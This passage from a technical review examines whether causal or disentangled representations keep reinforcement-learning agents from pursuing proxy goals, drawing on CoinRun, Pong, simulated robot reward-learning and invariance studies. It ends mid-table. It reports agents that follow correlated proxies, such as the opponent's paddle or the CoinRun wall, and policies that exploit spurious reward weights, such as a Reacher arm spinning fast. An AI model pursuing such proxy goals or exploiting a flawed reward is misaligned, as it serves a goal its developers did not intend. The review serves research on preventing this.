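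Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, explain why this happens to a common family of methods, which model images as the product of independent hidden factors. If the true factors are correlated, a model that gives each its own part will also assign probability to combinations that never occur in the data, so it will fit the data worse. Träuble and colleagues proved that a model with independent parts can fit such data perfectly only if its parts mix the correlated factors.

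Suppose the coin's position C and the wall's position W are jointly Gaussian, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.98. Their sum and difference are independent, so after rescaling, these mixtures would fit the model perfectly. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the sum a variance of 1.98 and the difference a variance of 0.02. The difference therefore accounts for 1 per cent of the total variance, and an encoder trained to compress its input may drop it. The encoder would then have a single number for the place where the coin and the wall usually are.

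Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on images in which they had correlated pairs of factors, such as object size and viewing angle. They examined the model with the best separation score among 180 trained on strongly correlated sizes and angles. Two parts of its encoding each mixed size and angle. One tracked variation along the correlation, and the other tracked the smaller variation across it, much like the sum and the difference in the calculation. The models could still handle unfamiliar combinations of the correlated factors, which suggests that they had mixed the factors without losing either.

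The researchers could separate the factors after training with a few labels, or during training with pairs of images that shared some factors. Both methods add information that the correlated images lacked. For control tasks, some researchers relax the independence requirement and penalise only conditional mutual information, the dependence that remains once other variables are known.

The correlation that misleads an agent about its goal can therefore also merge the correlated variables in its encoding. In the original CoinRun levels, an encoder could store one position for both the coin and the wall and still rebuild every screen. With only one variable for both, the agent could not list the coin and the wall as rival explanations of its reward, and a developer inspecting the encoding would not see that they needed separating. If the coin moved in a test level, the encoder might still place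 it by the wall. Coins and walls look different, so a network might separate them without help, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

This strengthens the case that the training data is at fault, since levels with a displaced coin would help to separate the variables as well as settle the goal. But an encoder can learn the variables from levels without rewards, whereas settling the goal requires a correct reward in a case that distinguishes the possible goals. If rewards are hard to obtain or unreliable, developers could collect many levels without rewards to learn the variables, and only a few with rewards to choose between them. Part of the efficiency that the optimists promise would then come from using data that is easier to collect.

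### What acting adds and what a trained policy takes away

An agent has an advantage over a learner that only watches, because its actions can be interventions. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes an experiment with rats that had learned that a light causes both a noise and the arrival of food. The experimenters then gave the rats a lever that produced the noise. After pressing it by accident, the rats searched for food less eagerly than when the noise occurred without a lever press. One explanation is that they recognised their own action as the cause of the noise, so the noise was no longer evidence of the light or the food. The experiment does not show that the rats could plan an intervention to obtain food.

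An agent can intervene only on what it can affect, which limits what it can learn. CITRIS recovers the part of a variable that the available interventions change, called the minimal causal variable. In the paper's example, a ball moves around inside one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the other box without changing its position within the box. The method can link which box the ball is in to the intervention, but not the ball's position within the box, and the reward might depend on either.

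In CoinRun, the agent can't move the coin or the wall, so the interaction signals for both positions would be zero at every step. Lippe and colleagues proved that if two variables are only ever intervened on together, or never intervened on, then in some systems no method can use the images and labels to tell them apart.

The program that generates the levels sets the positions of the coin and the wall, and developers could record its settings as if they were an agent's actions. In the original levels, however, the program always moves the two together, which is the other case the proof covers. Choosing interventions to find out what reward depends on is a further problem that arises only once the agent can represent the alternatives.

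Training tends to narrow the range of actions further. Lippe and colleagues collected their kitchen data by choosing a random valid action at every step, but an agent that had learned to cook would not act at random. If it always turned on the stove and put the plate down at the same moment, the stove and the plate would have the same pattern of interactions in its data. An agent that had become good at CoinRun would produce thousands of similar runs to the right. This is the same policy confounding that affected the coffee robot. Data from early in training, when the agent still acts more or less at random, may be better for learning causal variables than data from the finished policy. Developers could also have a separate agent explore without regard to reward.

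### How far this is from the scenes agents face

CITRIS gives some reason to expect that an encoder can represent new objects correctly. Lippe and colleagues trained a version of it to separate the causal variables, using interventions on computer-generated scenes with objects of five shapes, and then tested the encoding on two other shapes. The average R² was 0.98 for the familiar shapes and 0.94 for the unfamiliar ones. But the part of the system that compressed the images had already been trained on all seven shapes, so the two shapes were new only to the step that separated the variables.

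Research since then has continued to rely on interventions. Later papers in the spirit of *BISCUIT* include *Do-JEPA* (2026), on interventions in latent world models, which predict the future in a compressed encoding instead of in pixels, and *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026), on learning causal structure from pixels. The systems studied outside simulation are still modest, such as the deliberately simple one in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025).

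Even a game like CoinRun violates assumptions that the kitchen was built to satisfy. The screen shows only part of a level, so no encoder can read the coin's position from the image when the coin is out of view. The theorems for CITRIS and BISCUIT also assume a fixed list of variables. The kitchen always contained the same nine objects, but a level generator can add an enemy or remove a ledge from one level to the next. An encoder for such a game must represent a changing set of objects and still recognise the coin as the same kind of object wherever it appears.

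## What agents do when the causal variables are supplied

An encoder that separates the coin from the wall is useful only if the agent then relies on the coin. Researchers can test this reliance separately by giving an agent the variables instead of pixels and checking which ones its behaviour depends on. If separate variables were enough to keep an agent from following a proxy, these agents would avoid the mistakes of agents trained on images.

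### Pong with named objects

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents of this kind on Pong and eight other Atari games. Their design builds on concept bottleneck models, which translate an input into a short list of properties that people can read and base every decision on that list. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose each move in three stages:

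1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, size, colour and position in the current and previous frames.
2. A set of fixed functions computes relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses a move from these numbers.

Only the action selector learns to play. The researchers first train it as a small neural network with PPO, then fit a decision tree that imitates the network. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, so a person can trace how it chose any move. In a skiing game, for example, one tree steered right because the skier was more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

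Delfosse and colleagues extracted the objects with OCAtari, which reads them from the game's memory, so the extractor did not have to learn anything either, and the positions were almost perfect. They also trained network versions of the agents with 5 per cent of detections missing and random position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. These agents played about as well in every game except Kangaroo.

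A game of Pong runs to 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. In the ordinary version, the SCoBots averaged 17.2 and the pixel-based agents 16.4, while random play scores about −20.7. But the decision tree showed that the SCoBot placed its paddle according to its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996.

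A correlation of 0.996 leaves only 1 − 0.996² ≈ 0.008 of the variance in the ball's height unexplained. A player who estimated the ball's height from the opponent's paddle would typically be wrong by about 9 per cent of the height's standard deviation (√0.008 ≈ 0.09). Because a paddle has some length, the player may often still hit the ball despite an error of that size. Following the opponent's paddle therefore probably lost little reward in training, just as heading for the corner lost the mouse little when the cheese was nearby.

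### Hiding the opponent or stopping it

Delfosse and colleagues used two modified games to test whether their agents depended on the opponent's paddle. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, it stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

In NoEnemy, the pixel-based and object-based agents both fell to the level of random play. The object-based agent still received the ball's exact position but had not learned to play from it. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had not revealed this problem. For the pixel-based agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily have concluded that the agents were following the ball.

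NoEnemy has a weakness as a test because it removes one of the agent's inputs. An agent that followed the ball and used the opponent's position only to aim its shots might also play badly without that input. LazyEnemy keeps every object in view and changes only how the opponent moves, so it is closer to an intervention on a single causal mechanism.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used LazyEnemy in a larger study of Atari games, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, kept overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The table gives the scores of six kinds of pixel-based agent. DQN learns a value for each action, and C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of it.

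| Agent | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily, which supports the 2024 finding with a wider range of agents. IMPALA, a method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, still won. The same correlation was present in its training, so training with that correlation does not always make agents depend on the paddle. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method made it more robust, but it also used a different network from most of the others, so either difference could explain the result.

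### The wrong goal or the wrong information

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure goal misalignment, meaning that the agent optimises a side-goal that agreed with the intended goal only in training. The side-goal would be something like "stay level with the opponent". One could also describe the agent as trying to return the ball but misjudging where it is, as Blüml and colleagues do when they write that agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height.

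Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a low-scoring agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its movements in the modified game are better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by a fixed rule. NoEnemy looks like a capability failure, since there is no visible paddle to stay level with and the agents do no better than chance. LazyEnemy could be either. If the agent's paddle reliably lined up with the motionless opponent, "stay level with the opponent" would explain its behaviour well, and the low score would be due to goal misgeneralisation. It would be a capability failure if the paddle wandered. Scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, and neither study reports a test that compares the paths of the two paddles.

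Pong is therefore weaker evidence about goals than CoinRun, where the agent visibly travels to the wrong place, but it is good evidence about causal confusion more broadly. The agents received the ball and the opponent's paddle as separate, accurate and named variables, but this did not stop them from relying on the paddle, which was only correlated with success.

### When the simpler rule is the wrong one

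The optimists' argument requires a preference for using few variables as well as separation of the variables. That preference does not favour "match the ball's height" over "match the opponent's height", the rule that Delfosse and colleagues found in Pong, because each rule needs only one distance. Nor does it favour the coin over the wall.

A preference for simplicity can favour the wrong variable. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* introduces COMET, a program that had access to the console's memory and searched for short formulas to predict how the relevant values change. Its data came from about 8,000 steps of human play. In Pong, the opponent moves down when the ball is below its paddle and up when the ball is above. COMET instead selected a shorter formula that is right most of the time, in which the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed.

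COMET made a similar mistake in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. One memory value is −1 throughout play and changes to 0 only when the game ends. COMET's formula for how some of the cars move used this value instead of the constant −1, but the cars kept the same speed when the researchers changed the value. They propose that a future version should make such changes itself, or use a language model to choose the more plausible rule. They did not train agents on COMET's models, so the work shows how a causal model can be wrong but not how an agent using it would behave.

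### Simplified games and object-based agents

Pong may be unrepresentative, since few games have an opponent that follows the ball so closely. Blüml and colleagues looked for similar failures in other games, most of which they made easier. Even a competent player may do worse when a game becomes harder, so a drop in score there is weak evidence of such a failure. But if people do better after a change and an agent does much worse, the new game's difficulty cannot explain the agent's drop.

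About 130 participants were each assigned to one of 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, they played the original game for 15 minutes and a modified version for another 15. On average, people improved in 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze and a bank-robbing game with additional police cars. IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents dropped further.

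Agents that received lists or maps of objects generally adapted better than a pixel-based agent trained with the same algorithm. As expected, colour changes hardly affected them. The SCoBots with decision trees lost less than 30 per cent of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to the rules caused large drops in all the object-based agents. Blüml and colleagues conclude that object-based input helps but is not enough.

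These drops have several causes, many unrelated to proxies. In Freeway, the pixel-based PPO agent's score fell from 31 to about 8 when every car was stopped, which looks like a capability failure because the agent only had to walk across the road. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, the same agent's score fell from 13,525 to zero when the researchers removed the monkeys and coconuts that could harm her. But the original game gives more points for punching monkeys than for reaching the joey, so an agent that looks for monkeys has learned what its reward favoured, which is closer to goal misspecification. The study is strong evidence that named objects do not make agents robust, but it does not measure how often agents with named objects pursue the wrong goal.

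### Learning a reward from named features

An agent that plans could use causal variables in its reward model instead of its policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether a reward model given the relevant variables learns which ones matter. Their three main tasks were simulated. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

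The reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. It assumes that the probability of preferring trajectory B to trajectory A depends on their total rewards:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A)=\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

For example, if B has a total reward of 3 and A has 1, the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward function r until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences.

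Tien and colleagues tested preference-based reward learning under favourable conditions. They produced 324 trajectories by mixing a skilled policy's actions with random ones, which gave 52,326 pairs. They used the true reward function to rank each pair, so the preferences contained no human error. The reward model's inputs were named quantities such as joint angles and distances, and they included everything needed to work out the true reward. They then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward.

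| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The reward models predicted preferences well, but policies trained on them behaved poorly. These failing policies received higher learned rewards than the successful ones, so policy training was not at fault. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

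The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Its true reward depends only on the tip's distance from the target and the force the joints apply, but joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data. The reward model gave speed a small positive weight, and the policy then reached speeds far beyond any in that data. With a weight of 0.01, a speed of 2 would add only 0.02 to the reward, too little to change many comparisons, but a speed of 100 would add 1 at every step. High accuracy on new comparisons didn't reveal the problem because they came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data.

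In Reacher, as in Pong, a person removed the irrelevant features from the model's inputs, rather than the learner learning to ignore them. Removing them greatly improved performance, and the arm did worse the more of them the researchers left in.

Results on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, offer the optimists some support. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the supplied features. After training on 780 comparisons, the learned reward was higher for a poor policy than for a good one, but after 52,326 it was higher for the good one. The policy trained on this second reward still performed poorly. A reward that is almost identical to one named variable may therefore be learnable from enough ordinary data.

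These are failures of the reward model, not of an agent trained on a correct reward, but they are relevant to whether a planner could base its reward model on the coin. A reward model given the coin, the wall and a hundred other variables might still give the wall a weight that does no harm until a planner exploits it.

### A cause used in the wrong way

Removing irrelevant features did not help in Feeding, because the model had learned the wrong relationship between the reward and a feature that does affect it. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth in any direction. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward movement in that direction without learning where to stop. As a result, the robot brought the spoon up to the person's head and then behind it.

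A simplified, one-dimensional version shows why the training data did so little to prevent this. Here d is the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it.

| Position of the spoon | d | Correct reward, −\|d\| | Learned reward, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the mouth | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the mouth | 10 | −10 | 10 |

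The two formulas give the same result whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth. Both use only the right variable, so neither separating the variables nor preferring fewer of them can favour the correct formula. The optimists' argument holds only if the learned function also gives the right goal for values that never occurred in training, and in this example it does not. Training examples with the spoon behind the head would correct the error, as the advocates of better data would predict.

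The failure on Itch Scratching had a different cause. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved more than a minimum distance since its last contact, and does not press too hard. The model received the tool's position, the force and their previous values, but it did not learn to combine them. More data, a larger network and removing irrelevant features did not solve the problem. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single feature, "scratched", which recorded whether the robot had made a proper scratching motion.

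Tien and colleagues suspect that the model tends to learn correlations that involve a few variables and hold throughout a trajectory. The true rule involves many variables, each of which matters only in some situations. A preference for few variables could therefore make the model more likely to learn a proxy until someone supplies the right variable. Position and force are causal variables by ordinary standards, but the reward is a simple function only of a variable built from them. An agent that learns to represent every object and force separately might still lack the variable that its goal depends on.

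### Colour, shape and colour channels

The variables that people name may also differ from what an agent responds to. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow line, and it then usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. This suggests that it had learned to pursue a colour rather than a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They first noticed that the original comparison was flawed, because shrinking the image before the network received it made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours to remove this difference, and most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

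The researchers suggest that the agents had learned to rely on individual colour channels rather than on yellow itself. A screen represents each colour with separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a pure red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to be choosing by colour. When the researchers gave agents a choice between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. These preferences accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often the agents took the yellow gem over the red line.

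The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. In another test, only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one agent may not hold for another trained the same way.

These agents learned from pixels, so the study does not test the effect of supplying the variables. It shows that an outside observer can easily name the wrong variable. A developer who diagnosed a preference for colour might replace colour with brightness in the agent's input, and would have little reason to examine the individual channels.

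### Variables that people can see and remove

Delfosse and colleagues corrected their Pong agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects, along with irrelevant properties such as colour. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play NoEnemy. It won by hitting steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach, so it didn't need the opponent's position.

Their result suggests a fourth view of causal variables, that named variables help mainly because people can see which ones an agent uses and remove the wrong ones. The researchers, not the agent, worked out that the ball mattered more than the opponent's paddle, and the list of objects gave them a simple way to act on this. With a pixel-based agent, they could have hidden the opponent in every training image, but without the decision tree they might not have realised that they needed to.

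Removing a variable from an agent's inputs can work even when the training data fit more than one goal. The proof about the two CoinRun developers assumed that they trained identical agents on identical inputs. If one developer deleted the wall from the inputs and the other deleted the coin, their agents could learn different goals from the same levels. Each developer would be using their knowledge of the intended goal to choose what to delete. Otherwise, the agents would need training levels in which reaching the coin and reaching the wall are rewarded differently.

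However, the developer must know which variable to delete. Pong has three moving objects, and anyone who has played it knows that the ball matters. In Reacher, the researchers could list the irrelevant features because they had the formula for the true reward. Without such a formula, as with the reward models used to train language models, a developer has to judge each variable's relevance and may not have a list of named variables to start from.

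Leaving a cause of reward out of a reward model's inputs can make the agent fail. In one set of Feeding experiments, the success rate was 97.3 per cent when the reward model's inputs included every cause of reward. It was 4.0 per cent when they left out information about the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. Yet a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without information about the food. A developer who saw that a policy could succeed without a variable might wrongly conclude that the reward model did not need it either.

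An agent may also need the misleading variable for something else. The CoinRun agent must detect walls to get past them, so a developer would have to remove the end wall from the part of the agent that chooses a goal and keep it in the part that finds a route. An ordinary actor doesn't have these separate parts. Even removing the wall successfully might not be enough, because the agent could still follow the proxy "run right" without any information about the wall, using only the controls it needs to play.

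Finally, deleting variables cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Delfosse and colleagues had to add a reward for moving towards the joey to make the kangaroo climb to it, after which their agents completed the level. An added reward can also favour the wrong behaviour. In the skiing game, they first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next pair of flags, hoping the skier would learn to pass between them. The skier instead stopped between the flags and stayed there until they also rewarded speed.

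## Whether learned representations hold up when correlations change

Researchers gave the Pong agents and simulated robots their variables. An agent that starts from images has to learn its own encoding, and a correlation in training can distort the encoding as well as the behaviour. Several teams have trained agents to learn a disentangled, invariant or causal representation, then changed a correlation or some other feature of the environment. They mostly measured how much reward the agents lost, which is weaker evidence about goals than seeing an agent competently pursue a different goal.

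### A pole whose colour gives away its length

Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the clearest experiment of this kind. They used four simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. Each task had two versions of the body, A and B, which differed in details such as the length of a part and so needed different policies. During training, A was blue in 95 per cent of its episodes and green in the rest, with the colours reversed for B.

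An agent can tell the bodies apart by their shape or, more easily, by their colour. A policy that relies on colour identifies the body correctly in 95 per cent of training episodes. If the researchers reverse the correlation, so that A is usually green, the same policy is right 5 per cent of the time. If they make colour independent of shape, it is right half the time. Neither change affects a policy that relies on shape.

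The remaining 5 per cent of training episodes were distinguishing cases. Whenever A appeared in green, an agent relying on colour used the wrong movements and could lose reward. The experiment therefore tests whether a better encoding helps an agent learn from a few exceptions, but not whether the agent could learn the task without any. The exceptions were more common than the displaced coins in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, where 2 per cent was enough to make the failure much less common.

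### Why the features need only conditional independence

Many disentanglement methods train an encoder to make its features statistically independent. Here, one feature cannot accurately track the body and another its colour while the two stay independent. The two bodies are equally common, so identifying which one is present takes one bit of information, and the colour provides about 0.71 bits of that. Two accurate features would share those 0.71 bits, so a method that penalises shared information would push the encoder to blur or merge them.

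Dunion and colleagues require only that a feature share no information with the others once its own past and the agent's past actions are known. If the previous frame already showed that the body was A, the colour adds no information about which body it is now, so the encoder can keep both features.

A causal graph shows which variables to condition on. In the graph, each true feature of the scene produces one feature of the encoding, the agent chooses its action from the whole encoding, and the action affects what happens next. Two features can be correlated because an earlier action changed both. Conditioning on past actions removes this correlation but creates another, because each action depends on both features. Knowing the action and one feature reveals something about the other, just as knowing the sum of two numbers and one of them lets you work out the other. Also conditioning on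 one feature's own past removes this new correlation, along with any that existed when the episode began.

Using the whole history would be unwieldy, so the method uses only the previous step. For feature n of the encoding z, the condition is $c_t^n=(z_{t-1}^n,a_{t-1})$, where a is the action. The quantity to minimise is the conditional mutual information

$$I(z_t^n;z_t^{-n}\mid c_t^n)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z_t,c_t^n)\,\big\|\,p(z_t^n,c_t^n)\,p(z_t^{-n}\mid c_t^n)\big].$$

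Here $z_t^{-n}$ stands for all the other features, and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero only if they are the same. The encoding has 56 features, so calculating this directly would be hard. The researchers instead train a second network, called a discriminator, to compete with the encoder:

1. For each feature, the program finds the five moments in a batch of experience whose previous value of that feature and previous action are most similar to the present case.
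2. It makes shuffled encodings by keeping that feature and taking the others from these similar moments.
3. The discriminator learns to tell real encodings from shuffled ones.
4. The encoder learns to make them indistinguishable, while also learning from the agent's reward as usual.

If a feature shared information with the others beyond what the condition explains, shuffling would produce mismatched combinations, and the discriminator could detect them.

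In theory, this does not guarantee that shape and colour end up in separate features. Both stay fixed throughout an episode, so a feature that mixed them could also be predicted perfectly from its own previous value, and its conditional mutual information would also be zero. The evidence that the encoder separated them is therefore empirical. Maps of which pixels influenced each feature showed that some features concentrated on the length of the pole, whereas the ordinary encoder had combined many parts of the image in one feature.

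### What happened when the colours switched

The researchers added their method, CMID, to SVEA, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains on altered copies of its images to make agents more robust. They also tested TED, a method designed for independent factors (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2022, *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*). TED trains the encoder so that a classifier, considering each feature separately, can tell consecutive frames from unrelated ones. The table gives average returns after the correlation reversed, before any further training.

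| Task | SVEA | SVEA with TED | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | 233 | 577 | 746 |
| Walk | 461 | 543 | 794 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 634 | 755 | 940 |
| Stand on one leg | 686 | 624 | 826 |

CMID's gain in return over SVEA averaged 77 per cent across the four tasks and both changes, reversal and independence. Much of this comes from the pole task, where the gain after reversal was 220 per cent. The median of the eight gains is about 52 per cent. Each return is an average over only five random seeds. In the one-legged task after reversal, the standard error of SVEA's score was 171, larger than the gap between its score and CMID's. TED's gain over SVEA averaged about 35 per cent, but TED scored below SVEA in two of the eight comparisons.

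The researchers also tested agents from the pole task on 216 unseen colours. The average return was 692 with CMID and 220 without it, but CMID took 67 per cent longer to run on average.

SVEA and CMID both trained with exceptions in 5 per cent of episodes, but CMID made much better use of them. This is good evidence for the optimists' claim that an agent that separates variables needs fewer distinguishing cases. With exceptions in only 1 per cent of episodes, CMID did worse, though still much better than SVEA.

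The evidence about goals is indirect, because the scores measure lost reward and do not show whether any agent was competently pursuing a different goal. An agent that mistakes one pole for the other is presumably still trying to swing it up but uses the wrong movements, which looks like causal confusion leading to a capability failure. SVEA also struggled before the switch, particularly with the rarer combinations of body and colour.

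### Predictors that work in every environment

CMID learns from all its episodes together. Another approach is to sort the training data into environments and rely only on relationships that are the same in all of them. This is the idea behind the invariant predictors that Langosco and colleagues suggested as a remedy. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a version for learned features in 2019, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). An encoder Φ turns the raw data into features, and a predictor w uses them to estimate a target such as reward. If R_e is the average error in environment e, the objective is

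$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e.$$

The encoder must therefore find features for which one predictor is the best choice in every environment at once.

Suppose the positions of the coin and the wall each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 in one set of levels and 0.5 in another. If the encoder keeps only the wall's position, the best estimate of the coin's position is 0.9 times the wall's in the first set and 0.5 times the wall's in the second. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires the same predictor to be best in both sets, so it rules out this encoder. An encoder that keeps the coin's position meets the requirement, because the best weight on that position is 1 in both sets. In the original CoinRun levels the correlation is always 1, so an encoder that keeps only the wall's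 position would meet it too.

The constraint is hard to enforce with neural networks, so the practical method, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_w R_e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here Φ makes the predictions itself, w is a single number that scales them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment. This is a much weaker test than checking whether any other predictor would do better.

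*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that this weakness matters even in very simple problems modelled on the examples that motivated IRM. The practical version of IRM can miss the natural invariance and generalise worse than ordinary training. It can also choose a poor predictor after finding the right invariance. These problems arise even with unlimited data, and sampling error makes them worse.

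A method can also appear to pass the test without learning anything. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares several methods on coloured handwritten digits, a standard test in which colour predicts the label in training but not afterwards. Lower loss is better, and the oracle shows what a learner could achieve with the right features. MRI is the alternative the paper proposes.

| Method | Loss in training | Loss after the change |
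|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| IRMv1, simple penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, stricter optimisation | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| MRI, stricter optimisation | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Oracle | 0.57 | 0.58 |

A model that guesses, giving each of two labels a probability of one half, has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. With the simple penalty, IRMv1 seems to have guessed instead of relying on colour. In an easier version of the test, stricter optimisation reduced its loss on data where the correlation had changed to 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for the oracle. These losses measure prediction error, so they don't show how an agent would behave.

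Having too few environments causes another problem that better optimisation can't fix. Suppose a game displays two gauges that respond to reward, each with some random noise. In one set of levels, the first gauge responds with strength 0.9 and the second with strength 0.5. In another set, the strengths are swapped. Each gauge fails the invariance test on its own, but their sum passes because it responds with strength 1.4 in both sets. If reward depends partly on chance, adding this sum to the coin's position will improve predictions in training, so IRM will tend to keep it. The learned model's predictions will go wrong in levels where the strengths don't add up to 1.4. A third set of levels could make the sum fail the test, but a game with more proxies would need more sets.

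*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) applies invariant prediction to reinforcement learning. In a block MDP, many images can show the same underlying state, for example against different backgrounds, but each image corresponds to only one state. The paper proposes two methods. The first starts with given variables and searches for the causal ancestors of reward, which are the variables that affect it directly or through others. Under suitable conditions, it finds exactly those variables with a chosen degree of confidence. The second learns to encode images using an objective similar to IRM's.

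Keeping only the causal ancestors of reward is sensible for an agent that needs to plan a route, but it does not remove every proxy. The keys in the maze of chests are ancestors of reward, and so are walls, because they block the agent's way. An invariant encoding could leave out the background colour, but it would have to keep the wall that the CoinRun agent ran to.

### When disentanglement made no difference

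In the largest of these studies, disentanglement did not help agents generalise. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 240 encoders on images of a robotic finger and a cube. They then froze the encoders and used their outputs to train 11,520 policies to touch the cube or push it to a target.

The researchers trained the policies on cubes of four colours, then tested them with colours used to train only the encoder, with colours new to both, with a sphere instead of a cube, and on a real robot. In the touching task, policies with more disentangled encoders did slightly better on colours from the encoder's training. But disentangled encodings also tend to be more informative, meaning that a small network can recover the true positions and angles from them more accurately. Once the researchers adjusted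 for this, the link between disentanglement and performance disappeared.

They also considered that training might not have encouraged the policies to take advantage of separate variables, so they penalised the weights in the policy's first layer to push it towards using fewer variables. The penalty improved generalisation overall, but disentanglement again showed no clear connection with success.

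A better predictor was how accurately a small network could estimate the cube's position and angle from the encoding after a similar change in the images. Some failures in new conditions may therefore come from poor perception, even if the agent relies on the right variables.

The result is compatible with the experiment with coloured poles, because the two teams tested different kinds of change. The robot's cube had a random colour in every training episode, so colour gave no clue to where the cube was or what to do with it, and the policies had no colour proxy to unlearn. Many of them coped with new colours and shapes whatever encoder they used. The average success score for touching a sphere in the training colours was 95 per cent. The study therefore counts against the general claim that disentanglement makes agents robust, but provides little evidence about what happens when a correlation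 breaks. It measured reward and success, and did not check whether agents competently pursued a wrong goal.

### Learning which variables affect which

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning*, studied the causal links between variables separately from the encoding, by giving their agents the true variables and having them learn the graph. Their method, GRADER, repeats a cycle:

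1. The agent acts and records what changes.
2. A statistical test checks whether each variable or action at one step is related to each variable at the next, and the program draws an arrow where it is.
3. A small network for each variable learns to predict its next value from its parents alone.
4. A planner simulates random sequences of actions with these networks and takes the first action of the best sequence.

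The researchers tested GRADER on tasks with correlations that disappeared after training. In Unlock, an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. The key and door were always in the same row during training but not in the test. In Stack, objects of the same shape always had the same colour in the training goals. In Crash, the agent had to cause a collision between a car and a pedestrian, who always started the same distance apart in training. To see what the graph contributed, they compared GRADER with a version whose graph included every possible arrow.

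| Task | All arrows, correlation kept | GRADER, correlation kept | All arrows, correlation removed | GRADER, correlation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 92.9 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 97.6 |
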